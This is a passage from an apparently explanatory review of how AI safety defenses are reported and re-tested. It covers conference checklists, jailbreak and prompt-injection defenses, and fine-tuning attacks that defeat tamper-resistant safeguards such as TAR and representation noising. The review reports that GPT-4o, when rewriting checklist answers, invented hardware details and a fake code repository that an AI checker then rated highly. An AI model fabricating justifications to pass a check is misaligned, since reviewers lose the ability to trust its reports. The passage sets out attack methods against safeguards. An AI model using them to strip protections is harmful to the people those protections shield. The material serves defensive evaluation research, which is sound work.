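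None of this can show that checklists caused a change. Code sharing was already growing by four to six points a year at every conference before its checklist. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the conferences may have introduced their rules in response to the same movement toward openness that was changing the papers. Authors also choose where to submit, so a conference with a checklist may attract authors who would have shared their code anyway. And all five conferences adopted a checklist or something similar, so there is no comparison group.

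For the same reasons, the study cannot show that checklists had no effect. Growth in open code might have slowed without them, and a share that is already high has less room to grow.

Coakley and colleagues recommend that authors share by default and be required to state why if they cannot. NeurIPS already asks authors to justify each answer, but nobody has to verify what they write. Keita and Homan point out in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) that someone who invented their results could answer "yes" to every item.

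Keita and Homan also doubt that conferences' current artifact checks help much. They cite a study by Olszewski and colleagues of nearly 750 machine learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40% of the papers included artifacts, and only 44% of those artifacts ran. Some of the conferences had introduced volunteer committees to check artifacts, but this made no statistically significant difference to how many were available or worked. At most venues, however, these checks are optional and happen after acceptance, so we cannot infer from this result what mandatory checks before acceptance would do.

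### The checklist assistant at NeurIPS 2024

In 2024 NeurIPS tried using a language model to compare authors' checklist answers with their papers. Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) built the tool on GPT-4 and describe it in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. For each of the fifteen questions then on the checklist, they gave the model the guidelines, the authors' answer and justification, and the whole paper with its appendices. The model returned written advice and a score, which authors saw as green ("no significant concerns") or orange ("needs improvement"). Participation was voluntary, and only the authors saw the results.

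The organizers received 539 registrations and 234 submissions from 184 different papers. The assistant gave every submission at least 8 orange marks out of 15, and it gave more than half of them 12 or more.

Among the 63 participants who answered surveys both before and after using the tool, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to make changes. Of the 52 written comments about problems with the tool, 20 described it as inaccurate and 14 as too strict. It asked one author for details about a thought experiment as if it were a real experiment. In another paper, it treated a discussion of "interpretability" as a sign that the study had used human subjects.

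Most of the changes were to the form. Of the 35 respondents who described what they would change, 14 said they would write fuller justifications, 6 would add details about experiments, data or computing, and 2 would correct a wrong answer. Forty papers went through the assistant twice. Authors had rewritten at least one justification for 39 of them, and more than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. Authors changed answers for 22 of the papers, usually only one each. The trial had no control group and the authors had volunteered, so some would probably have made these changes anyway.

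Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could improve their scores without improving their papers. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite only the justifications, using the assistant's feedback, in up to three rounds. Scores went up on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper and, in one case, made up a web address for a code repository, and the assistant gave these justifications full marks.

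A newer model would probably notice more contradictions between the form and the paper. But this assistant did not open links, and no model can tell a real repository from an invented one without doing so. A newer model would also have little to object to in a defense paper whose authors claim too much, because the text doesn't show whether another attack would succeed. Finding that out requires running the attack, which AI agents have begun to do.

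### What two defense papers answered

The published checklists of two well-known NeurIPS defense papers from 2024 differ a good deal.

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defense meant to stop a model partway through a harmful answer. Training changes the model's internal activations on harmful text until they no longer resemble the original model's, while keeping its activations on harmless text as they were. If an attacker gets past the refusal, the model may begin a harmful answer, but it soon switches to meaningless text.

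*Representation Noising* (2024), by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, presents a defense against fine-tuning, so it claims tamper resistance. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the training into three parts: the model gets worse at predicting harmful text, it keeps its ability on harmless tasks, and its activations on harmful text move toward random noise. The aim is to leave an attacker who has the weights with nothing useful to build on.

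| Item | Circuit breakers | Representation noising |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Reproducibility | Yes. The settings are in the paper and appendix. | Yes. The authors know of no missing details. |
| 5. Code and data | Yes. The code is in the supplement. | No. The code will follow "shortly". |
| 7. Error bars | No. The authors ran many different attacks instead. | Yes. They did significance tests for the major results. |
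| 11. Safeguards for release | Yes. The work introduces safeguards. | N/A. The paper is about constructing safeguards. |
| 13. New assets | Yes. The authors document how they trained the models. | N/A. Others can easily reproduce anything new. |

Neither team promised to release a checkpoint in these answers. The sample is only two papers, not chosen at random, so it cannot show how common such answers are, but it does show that the questions leave a lot of room for interpretation. Both teams answered item 11, on releasing risky models or data, as if it asked whether their paper was about safeguards. They gave nearly the same reason, but one answered "yes" and the other "N/A".

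According to the appendix of *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, the team used an uncensored model to write harmful requests and answers for training. Such a dataset could well need safeguards, but the paper's answer to item 11 does not mention the dataset.

The representation noising team explained in the checklist that they needed more time to make the code easy to run, and that the method "should be completely reproducible with ease" from the paper. The paper's appendix quotes cloud computing prices from July 31, 2024, after the May submission deadline, so they evidently revised the paper after submitting it but left the answer about the code unchanged. A published checklist can therefore be out of date, and a reader who wants to know whether the code was released has to look for it.

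NeurIPS accepted both papers despite their "no" answers, as the rules allow. The circuit breakers paper had no error bars, and the representation noising paper only promised code. Neither checklist shows whether a reviewer asked for the weights or for an adaptive attack, or whether the reply changed a score. Any such exchanges would be in the reviews on OpenReview, which NeurIPS links to from its page for the circuit breakers paper by Zou and colleagues.

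A code link in a defense paper reveals little about whether the model's weights are available. In *Vaccine*, a NeurIPS paper, Huang et al. (2024) train a model so that harmful examples in users' fine-tuning data disturb it less. Their abstract ends with a link to the code, which Coakley and colleagues would count as open code. A reader has to follow the link to find out whether the defended model is also available.

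### An outside test of circuit breakers

Zou and colleagues reported that six kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers succeeded an average of only 2.5% of the time. Translating harmful requests into six other languages worked 19.3% of the time on the original model and 3.5% with circuit breakers. Refusals of ordinary requests rose modestly, from 2.2% to 6.2%.

One of Zou and colleagues' attacks used the model's embeddings. A language model converts each piece of a word into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. An attacker who has the weights can skip the words and insert embeddings directly, including ones that match no word, and then adjust them step by step to make a harmful answer more likely. Zou and colleagues inserted 20 embeddings and adjusted them for up to 500 steps. They stopped early if the attack reached a set target, because continuing sometimes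 made the model's answers incoherent.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated this attack with a few simple changes in the summer of 2024 and reached a success rate of 100%. Zou and colleagues presented their paper months later, in December. Schwinn and Geisler could test the actual models because the circuit breakers team had shared its pretrained models as well as its code, although it had promised only the code in the checklist.

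A checker who reran the original embedding attack unchanged would only have confirmed a result that was far too optimistic, because the attack was not tuned well enough. Zou and colleagues had included this attack in their own tests, so they could not dismiss a better-tuned version as outside the threat model.

Circuit breakers may still be useful despite the re-test, because embedding attacks require the weights and can't be carried out through a chat window. Attackers limited to text seem to have had a much harder time. The Center for AI Safety, which counts circuit breakers among its own research, reported in its review of 2024 that it took twenty thousand attempts to jailbreak a model trained this way in a public contest with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. This is the organization's own claim about one model, but it fits the general pattern that attackers learn less from queries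 than from weights. However, the circuit breakers team wrote under item 11 that the work introduces safeguards to "existing open-weight models", and anyone attacking such a model has the weights that embedding attacks require.

The abstract in the proceedings claims that the method prevents harmful outputs "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". It does not specify a class of attacks, an attack budget or a maximum success rate, so readers cannot tell exactly what Schwinn and Geisler refuted. The claim is false if it covers attackers who have the model's weights. If it covers only text prompts, the embedding attack does not test it, and the twenty thousand contest attempts are better evidence.

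Reviewers could have had this model on their own computers without much trouble. Zou and colleagues trained circuit breakers as a low-rank adapter on every linear layer in the first 21 of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers. The rows and columns of the seven matrices in one layer add up to 81,920, so an adapter of rank r has

21 × 81,920 × r = 1,720,320 × r numbers,

or about 3.4 MB for each unit of rank at 2 bytes per number. Any rank up to 29 would fit into the 100 MB supplement that NeurIPS allows in 2026.

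### A defense that depends on the random seed

*Representation Noising* reports its main results for fine-tuning attacks that use 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples and three learning rates. The team scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples at the highest rate, 0.00008, the undefended Llama 2 7B chat model scored 0.73 and the defended model scored 0.12.

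An appendix describes attacks that defeated the defense. Raising the learning rate to 0.0003 brought the defended model to 0.74, no better than an undefended model. At a learning rate of 0.00008, one pass through the 10,000 examples failed but two succeeded. The authors explain that they left the stronger attack out of the main results because they wanted to show settings in which other methods worked. They list defeat at higher learning rates as a limitation in the checklist, but reviewers who skipped the appendix missed the numbers.

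The result also depends heavily on the random seed. The authors used seed 42 for the results they reported and tried two others:

| Seed | Fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.00008 |
|---|---|
| 42 | Withstands one pass through the data, fails after two |
| 17 | Withstands up to three passes |
| 7 | Fails after one pass |

The main results in *Representation Noising* come from one model rather than an average over seeds, and the paper gives the method's sensitivity to the random seed as the reason. A checker who followed the instructions exactly but picked seed 7 would get a model that fails an attack the published model withstood, while seed 17 would produce a model that looks better than the published one. Using the paper's seed, 42, would help, but different hardware or software versions can still lead to different weights. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that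 nothing new needs releasing because others can easily reproduce the work.

How well the defense works also depends on the attacker's data. The authors trained it on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. Fine-tuning on 100 other BeaverTails examples gave a harmfulness score of only 0.06, but 100 questions from a different collection, HEx-PHI, gave 0.74. When the authors added 230 other HEx-PHI questions to the defense training, the same attack reached only 0.01. The defense therefore generalizes to new examples of the kinds used in its training, and a defender has to guess which kinds an attacker will use. A precise claim would name the kind of data along with the number of examples and the learning rate.

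The NeurIPS program lists the paper under a title that makes a stronger claim, *Representation noising effectively prevents harmful fine-tuning on LLMs*. In the later title, the method is only "a defence mechanism against" harmful fine-tuning, which fits the appendix better. A reader can't tell from the two titles whether a reviewer asked for the change.

Checking the defense would have cost little. Training it took just under two hours on four graphics processors, which the authors price at about 2.80 Canadian dollars. One attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes. At the same prices, someone with the checkpoint could try ten combinations of learning rate and number of examples in under four and a half hours for about six dollars. If they didn't have the checkpoint, they would have to train a model first.

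## Image-classifier defenses and the practice of sharing models for attack

In 2018, researchers who re-tested image-classifier defenses mostly rebuilt them. By 2021 they could download more than 80 defended models from one public collection.

### Nine defenses from ICLR 2018

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, a calculation from the model's weights that shows how to change each pixel to push the model toward a mistake. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine of the eleven defenses accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, leaving out the two that came with mathematical proofs.

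Their attacks stayed within the limits that each paper had set, and defeated six of the nine defenses completely and one partially. All seven had made the gradient useless without removing the model's mistakes, so attacks that relied on the gradient failed even though the model could still be fooled. The two defenses that held up used adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it the correct answers for the images that fooled it. The better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories.

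Only four of the nine teams had published their complete code at the time. The re-testers built and released their own version of every defense. For PixelDefend, they used a newer version of one component because a trained model of it was available. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 46% to 9%, but the defense they tested was slightly different from the published one.

The researchers also rebuilt thermometer encoding, a defense that changes how the model represents colors, and had good evidence that their rebuild was faithful. When they ran the original paper's attack on a version with adversarial training, they got the reported accuracy of 80%. Their own attack reduced that version's accuracy to 30%. Because the first result matched, a faulty rebuild was unlikely to explain the second. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding thermometer encoding had made the model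 easier to attack.

The researchers recommended that authors release their code and a trained model along with a precise claim, and called this "perhaps the most useful method of making testable claims".

### Thirteen defenses in 2020

By 2020, authors were testing their defenses more carefully. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* reports that the share who tried adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. Yet the paper also describes successful attacks on all thirteen defenses it examined from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, twelve for images and one for speech recognition. The researchers chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported on every defense they initially selected.

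This time the re-testers had all the code and, for several defenses, the authors' trained models. One of these defenses was an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on the answer, and its authors had reported 48% accuracy under attack. The re-testers started with the authors' weights and evaluation code, so a badly rebuilt model could not explain a drop in accuracy. Changing a single setting of the attack cut accuracy to 26%, and further tuning and a second type of attack cut it to 0%.

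ME-Net, a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, supplied two trained models, and the re-testers reduced their accuracy from 35% to 15% and from 50% to 32%. The re-testers could not get a model for a third version, which combined a slower reconstruction method with adversarial training. Training one themselves would have taken roughly ten years of processor time, so they did not test it.

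The code for the attack originally used to test the speech defense had not been released, so the re-testers could only guess why that attack had been too weak.

Not every defense failed completely. The re-testers initially expected one that uses adversarially trained detectors to withstand their attacks. They reduced the accuracy of its stronger version from 55% to 37%, which is worse than ordinary adversarial training. Before publishing, they contacted the teams behind all thirteen defenses. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and one did not reply.

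### What RobustBench asks for

The 2020 team concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needed its own attack. More than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples had appeared by then, too many for re-testers to keep up with. As a compromise, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with a standard test, but admitted only the kinds of model for which such a test is usually reliable.

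A new entry has to meet three conditions:

- The model has usable gradients, gives the same answer every time, and does not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Defenses without these properties had often looked stronger than they were.
- A publicly available paper describes the method.
- The authors share the checkpoint with the maintainers, though they do not have to make it public.

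Authors who run the standard test themselves can get a temporary entry without a checkpoint. The maintainers mark the entry as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the checkpoint.

The test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. A model gets credit for an image only if all four fail. The attacks need no manual tuning, so nobody can accidentally weaken them with a bad setting, and the maintainers run them independently of the authors. Since an untried attack might do better, the score is only an upper limit on the model's true accuracy under attack. If somebody finds a more effective attack, the leaderboard shows that result too.

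One model had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%, but it scored 18.5% on AutoAttack and 7.4% after the maintainers strengthened one of AutoAttack's four attacks. They then added an automatic warning for cases like this, in which a gradient-free attack succeeds where the gradient-based ones fail.

The attack budget is the same for every entry in a category. On the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the full range. In 2021 the leaderboards had 127 entries, including some for ordinary image damage, and the maintainers had permission to publish 89 of the models. Anyone can load a published model with two lines of code.

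Before this collection existed, researchers usually tested new attacks on two well-known defended models per dataset. On one of these models, the best and second-best attacks differed by only 0.03 percentage points, too little to show which was better in general. Having dozens of models allowed much broader comparisons. Croce and colleagues also used the collection to show that several published defenses were much less robust than reported and that most robust models were less confident than their accuracy justified. Other groups used the models to test new attacks and study other properties of robust networks.

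The leaderboard also showed real progress. The top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 kept 66.56% accuracy under attack, compared with 47% for the best defense in the 2018 re-test at nearly the same budget. The 2021 entry used extra training data but was still a form of adversarial training.

An earlier website, RobustML, relied on volunteers to submit attacks, and too few did. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) suggests that one reason is that academics do not usually count breaking a single defense as a research contribution. The benchmark uses the code of published image defenses to test whether AI agents can break them without human help. If agents become good at this, re-testing defenses will depend less on whether an expert can publish a paper about the results.

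### SABRE and its four versions

Journals and conferences can accept a defense that never appears on a leaderboard. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted a defense called SABRE for 2024. SABRE filters an input before passing it to the classifier. The paper claimed that the defense cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) points to warning signs that reviewers could have found in the defense paper. On a speech dataset, the model was 84% accurate without an attack and 96% accurate under one of the attacks. In another experiment, it was 93% accurate even though the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, enough to turn any picture solid gray.

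The cause was a mistake in the evaluation code that gave the attack a poor substitute for the real gradient. When Carlini corrected one line, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The authors responded with new versions, and he broke each of them.

| Code | What the authors changed | CIFAR-10 accuracy under Carlini's attack |
|---|---|---|
| First version | | 0% |
| Second version | Added a rounding step that the paper does not describe | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
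| Third version, May 2024 | Made further changes and released a trained model | 0% |
| Fourth version, June 2024 | Removed the rounding | 4% |

The authors could not supply a trained model for the second version, so Carlini had to train one. They replied that the defense needed a different adjustment for CIFAR-10. They then released their own model, so they could no longer object to how Carlini had trained his. He broke the released model the same day.

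But it was still unclear which version the original paper had tested. The authors first told Carlini that they had left the rounding out of the released code by mistake, and later that the code without rounding matched their experiments. When he ran the fourth version with their standard attack, its accuracy was 100%, while the paper reported 93%. A copy of the code and model saved when the conference accepted the paper would have shown which version the claim was about.

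This account comes from the attacker, Carlini, but he prints the authors' response in full. They had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the most effective of several standard attacks for each input, and considered attacks designed against SABRE itself future work. Readers would not have known this from the paper, which claimed that SABRE was nearly as robust against adaptive attacks as against weak ones.

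### Twelve language-model defenses in 2025

Some of the same researchers then turned to language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as an email, to make it act against its user's wishes. Most of the papers that introduced these defenses had reported attack success rates close to zero.

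| Type of defense | Defense | Success rate in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Extra training | Circuit breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defense |

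Nasr and colleagues chose defenses that covered a range of techniques and tested them in different ways, so their results can't be used to rank the defenses. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much computing power an attacker would need. The MELON paper had passed review at ICML 2025 with "provable defense" in its title.

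The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the contestants as a group succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Language-model defenses have no equivalent of AutoAttack that comes close to replacing human attackers.

Nasr and colleagues used ordinary text to defeat circuit breakers on 100% of a standard set of harmful requests, whereas the re-test by Schwinn and Geisler used embeddings, which required access to the weights. The original claim therefore fails even if it covers only text prompts. However, the text attack used the probabilities that the model assigned to words, which a chat window normally hides, so an ordinary user might have a harder time.

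For most of the twelve defenses, the attackers sent inputs and scored the results. This let them test even Model Armor, a proprietary Google product. They used gradients on only one defense, RPO, and found gradient-based attacks unreliable for language models. They therefore ask authors to publish their code and provide an easy way to query the defense. The 2018 team asked for more, recommending that authors share the trained model. Query access suits the claims made for these defenses because, unlike claims of tamper resistance, they do not concern attackers who change the weights.

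### How far the comparison with image models holds

Image researchers could easily share their models. Several of the networks in the 2020 re-test were ResNet-18 models, which take up roughly 45 MB each, compared with 16 GB for Llama 3 8B. This size difference matters mainly during review, since authors can post even the larger file on a public hosting site after publication.

The difference in hazard is harder to overcome. Someone who fools a CIFAR-10 classifier makes it label a frog as a truck, and having the checkpoint gives them no dangerous knowledge. Image researchers therefore never had to decide who could be trusted with a model. RobustBench accepts checkpoints in confidence, but it has no procedure for judging whether an author's reason for secrecy is good. For language models, whether secrecy is justified depends partly on what is already public. An attacker who breaks a defended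 copy of Llama 3 8B gains little that the original doesn't offer, but one who breaks a defended version of an unreleased model could gain much more.

Image researchers also had a common way to measure an attack, so anyone could compare two defenses by testing them at the same limit, usually 8/255. Not all researchers accepted that limit. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls it unrealistically large because even simple detectors flag nearly all of the altered images.

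Language-model researchers have much less common ground than image-classifier researchers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) contrasts the well-defined problem of image classification with the ambiguity of natural language, and warns that the field could repeat the cycle of flawed defenses and corrected evaluations. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that the newer problems are less clearly defined, harder to solve, and harder to evaluate. An attacker may write almost anything, and someone has to judge whether the model's answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues found that automated judges can be fooled too, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

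Fine-tuning attacks are easier to measure, since a checker can count training steps and examples. But each team sets its own limits, so tamper resistance has no shared standard like 8/255. That would hinder a leaderboard like RobustBench. It matters less for requiring checkpoints, because the 2018 re-test used the limits in each defense's own paper and still refuted most of the claims.

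## Tamper-resistant safeguards tested again by other groups

When a checker breaks a tamper-resistant model, how the defense's authors can reply depends on who built the model. In one study of such safeguards, the checkers attacked the original authors' own checkpoints, including models trained with Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method that Tamirisa and colleagues introduced in 2024. In another study, the checkers rebuilt every defense before attacking it.

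### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR adapts adversarial training to defend against fine-tuning attacks. The developers simulate an attacker who fine-tunes the model, then adjust the weights to make the same fine-tuning less effective. The threat model covers only fine-tuning within a computing limit, so it excludes jailbreak prompts.

Training starts from the chat version of Llama 3 8B and has two stages. In the first, the developers add an ordinary unlearning safeguard. They assign a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) and train the model until its activations on hazardous text point toward those vectors, while still predicting harmless text well. This stage alone lowered the model's score on a test of hazardous biology to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

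In the second stage, the developers repeat a loop 750 times:

1. They fine-tune a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might, usually on hazardous text.
2. At points along those 64 steps, they measure how well the copy resists on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not use. This gives the tamper-resistance loss, L_TR.
3. They measure how well the original model still handles harmless text. This gives the retain loss, L_retain.
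4. They adjust the original weights θ to reduce both losses and discard the copy.

The quantity they minimize, averaged over the simulated attacks, is

λ_TR · L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where the two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. For biology they were 4 and 1.

The choice of L_TR made a large difference. An obvious choice is to make the attacker's prediction error as large as possible. With that choice, the model learned to make the error shoot up during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead maximized the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

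H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to token i as the next one. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, so a model with high entropy has almost no idea what comes next. This kept the attacker from making progress along the whole simulated attack.

L_retain has two parts: the ordinary prediction error on harmless text, and the squared distance between the model's current activations and its activations after the first stage.

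Step 4 uses an approximation because calculating exactly how a small change in θ would affect the result of 64 training steps is impractical for a model this size. The developers treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and apply the gradient they compute after the attack directly to the original weights.

### What TAR achieved and what its authors released

The main test was WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons rather than the hazardous details themselves. Tamirisa and colleagues attacked the biology model in 26 ways and the other two in 24, by default for 500 steps. They varied the data, the optimizer, the learning rate and other settings, and ran each attack with three seeds. These are the average scores in the revised paper, with RMU, an earlier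 unlearning method, for comparison:

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| TAR before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| RMU after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |

Resistance had a price. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, TAR cost the models 10.6 points on average.

The attacks were not fully independent of the defense, because Tamirisa and colleagues added some after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. Including a 64-step version of one such attack in training reduced the score after the 500-step version from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that developers can patch a known weakness, but not how TAR would do against an attack they had not thought of.

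They also tried TAR on refusals, with much less success. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Before tampering, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak, at 31.4% compared with 14.7%.

The paper states that its code and models are available, but at the time of the re-test, the only checkpoints for restricting hazardous knowledge were for biology. Outsiders could have collected similar training text for cybersecurity, since the original came from public write-ups of hacking contests. The chemistry training text was private, so outsiders could neither test that model nor rebuild it. Chemistry was also the domain where TAR's score after attack was closest to guessing.

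### The same attacks with different seeds

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-tested TAR and representation noising. ICLR published it in the same year as the TAR paper by Tamirisa and colleagues. The re-test used both teams' official code and checkpoints and only fine-tuning attacks, which both teams had claimed to resist. The representation noising team had written in its NeurIPS checklist that others could easily reproduce anything new, but it had released its defended Llama 2 model anyway.

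The code for representation noising always presented the attacker's training examples in the same order, and with that order Qi and colleagues reproduced the published results. Their first change was to shuffle the examples, running each attack five times in random order. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended model after the same attack. Every run attacked the same defended model file, so this variation is separate from the one in the appendix of *Representation Noising*, where different seeds produced different defended models.

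For TAR, they repeated three 1,000-step attacks from the original paper. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third raised the biology score to about 45%. When they ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, not far below the original model's score of about 70%.

An attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result, so a claim of tamper resistance should be judged against the attacker's best run.

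### Software, settings and prompts

The attacks on both defenses also succeeded more consistently when Qi and colleagues replaced each team's own training program with a widely used standard one. They found that the code for representation noising mistakenly trained the simulated attacker to predict the questions and the padding (filler that makes all texts the same length), not just the harmful answers. In addition, 75.3% of the test questions appeared in the data used to train the defense and to attack it. It's not obvious which side this overlap helped, since both had seen the questions.

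Small changes to the attacker's settings also mattered. Qi and colleagues needed the checkpoint to discover this, because they found it by watching how the training error changed during fine-tuning. TAR's protection seemed to depend on fine-tuning becoming unstable at the start. An ordinary adjustment avoided the instability and made the attack succeed reliably with almost the same amount of computation.

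They also objected to how the first version of the TAR paper summarized its results. It averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same text with different settings. Only two used low-rank adapters, and both teams found that these largely defeated the safeguard. An average hides such failures. If 24 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 70.5%, the average is

(24 × 25% + 2 × 70.5%) / 26 = 28.5%,

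which looks like a successful defense.

Qi and colleagues recovered knowledge from the first TAR checkpoint without fine-tuning it. The model scored about 25% on questions in the standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers. Query access would therefore have been enough to refute the claim that this model had lost the knowledge.

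The second checkpoint also showed signs of hidden knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone, and it recovered much of its knowledge of hazardous biology. A language model had selected that text by labeling passages as cellular biology or not, so some relevant passages may have remained. A control model that had never learned the biology, like the one Deeb and Roger used, would show how much a model could learn from the text alone. The evidence is clearer for representation noising, where fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. This took less computing than the largest attack in the original paper.

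### Damage to the rest of the model

Tamirisa and colleagues had measured general ability mainly with MMLU. A wider set of tests revealed much more damage.

| | Original Llama 3 8B | First TAR checkpoint | Second TAR checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
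| SORRY-Bench (harmful requests fulfilled) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The second checkpoint also often produced nonsense when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" Both checkpoints complied more often than the original model with other kinds of harmful requests. These results don't refute the claim about tampering, but a model that fails at school mathematics is much less useful than you would expect from its MMLU score.

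### The reply from TAR's authors

In an appendix to their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues accepted two of the criticisms. The data they had used to preserve general ability contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget. They cleaned the data and trained the second checkpoint with the same method and settings. Qi and colleagues tested it at their request and confirmed that changing the prompt format no longer revealed the knowledge.

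The other problem was that a software library had replaced the seeds they chose with a default. As a result, their test attacks presented examples in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training. After correcting this, they also found that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples. They maintained that nearly all attacks still gave consistent results at 500 steps.

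The mistake came to light because someone changed the test. A checker who only reran TAR's code would have had the same library problem and probably reproduced the original numbers.

The revised TAR paper claims resistance for 500 steps, while the original claimed it for up to 5,000, according to Qi and colleagues. Their attacks ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the original claim but do not directly test the revised one. In the revised paper's own tests, TAR resisted most attacks within 500 steps, but results were mixed against low-rank adapters and some learning rates.

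Qi and colleagues compare such a claim to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 safe withstands 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common tools. Buyers can use the rating because it specifies the tools and the time.

The two teams still disagree about how promising TAR is, but they agree on which model failed. Both checkpoints were public, so anyone could compare them. Qi and colleagues also consulted the researchers who developed each defense to make sure their own versions of the code were correct.

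### Six rebuilt defenses under longer training

TAR simulates attackers who train for 64 steps, and its paper reports that longer simulations produced longer-lasting resistance. But the defender has to stop at some point and release the model, and an attacker can then train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem affects the whole field. It examines fifteen defenses and concludes that each protects against a limited form of attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack, and that nothing maintains the protection once training goes beyond it.

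To test this, they applied six defenses to each of four open chat models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Zephyr 7B. The fifteen defenses they examined included TAR and representation noising, but they did not test those two.

| Defense | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|
| Vaccine | Trains refusals while disturbing the model's activations |
| VAA | Concentrates on the safety examples that the model forgets most easily |
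| SAM-unlearning | Unlearns in a way that should survive small changes to the weights |
| Booster | Simulates one harmful training step and penalizes the progress it makes |
| CTRAP | Simulates one harmful training step and trains the result to be useless |
| SDD | Pairs harmful requests with fluent but unrelated answers, so that undoing this damages the model |

Zloczower and colleagues fine-tuned each of the 24 defended models on 9,000 harmful examples at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run passed through the examples three times, in 3,375 steps. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness and general ability. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 using 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the attacker's data, and tested general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions. They attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

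In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372, though the smallest was only 0.022, which hardly counts as a successful attack. The defenses did worst on Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate. All six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one reached 0.528. Other combinations turned out quite differently at the same learning rate:

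| Defended model | Harmfulness | General ability, from release to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
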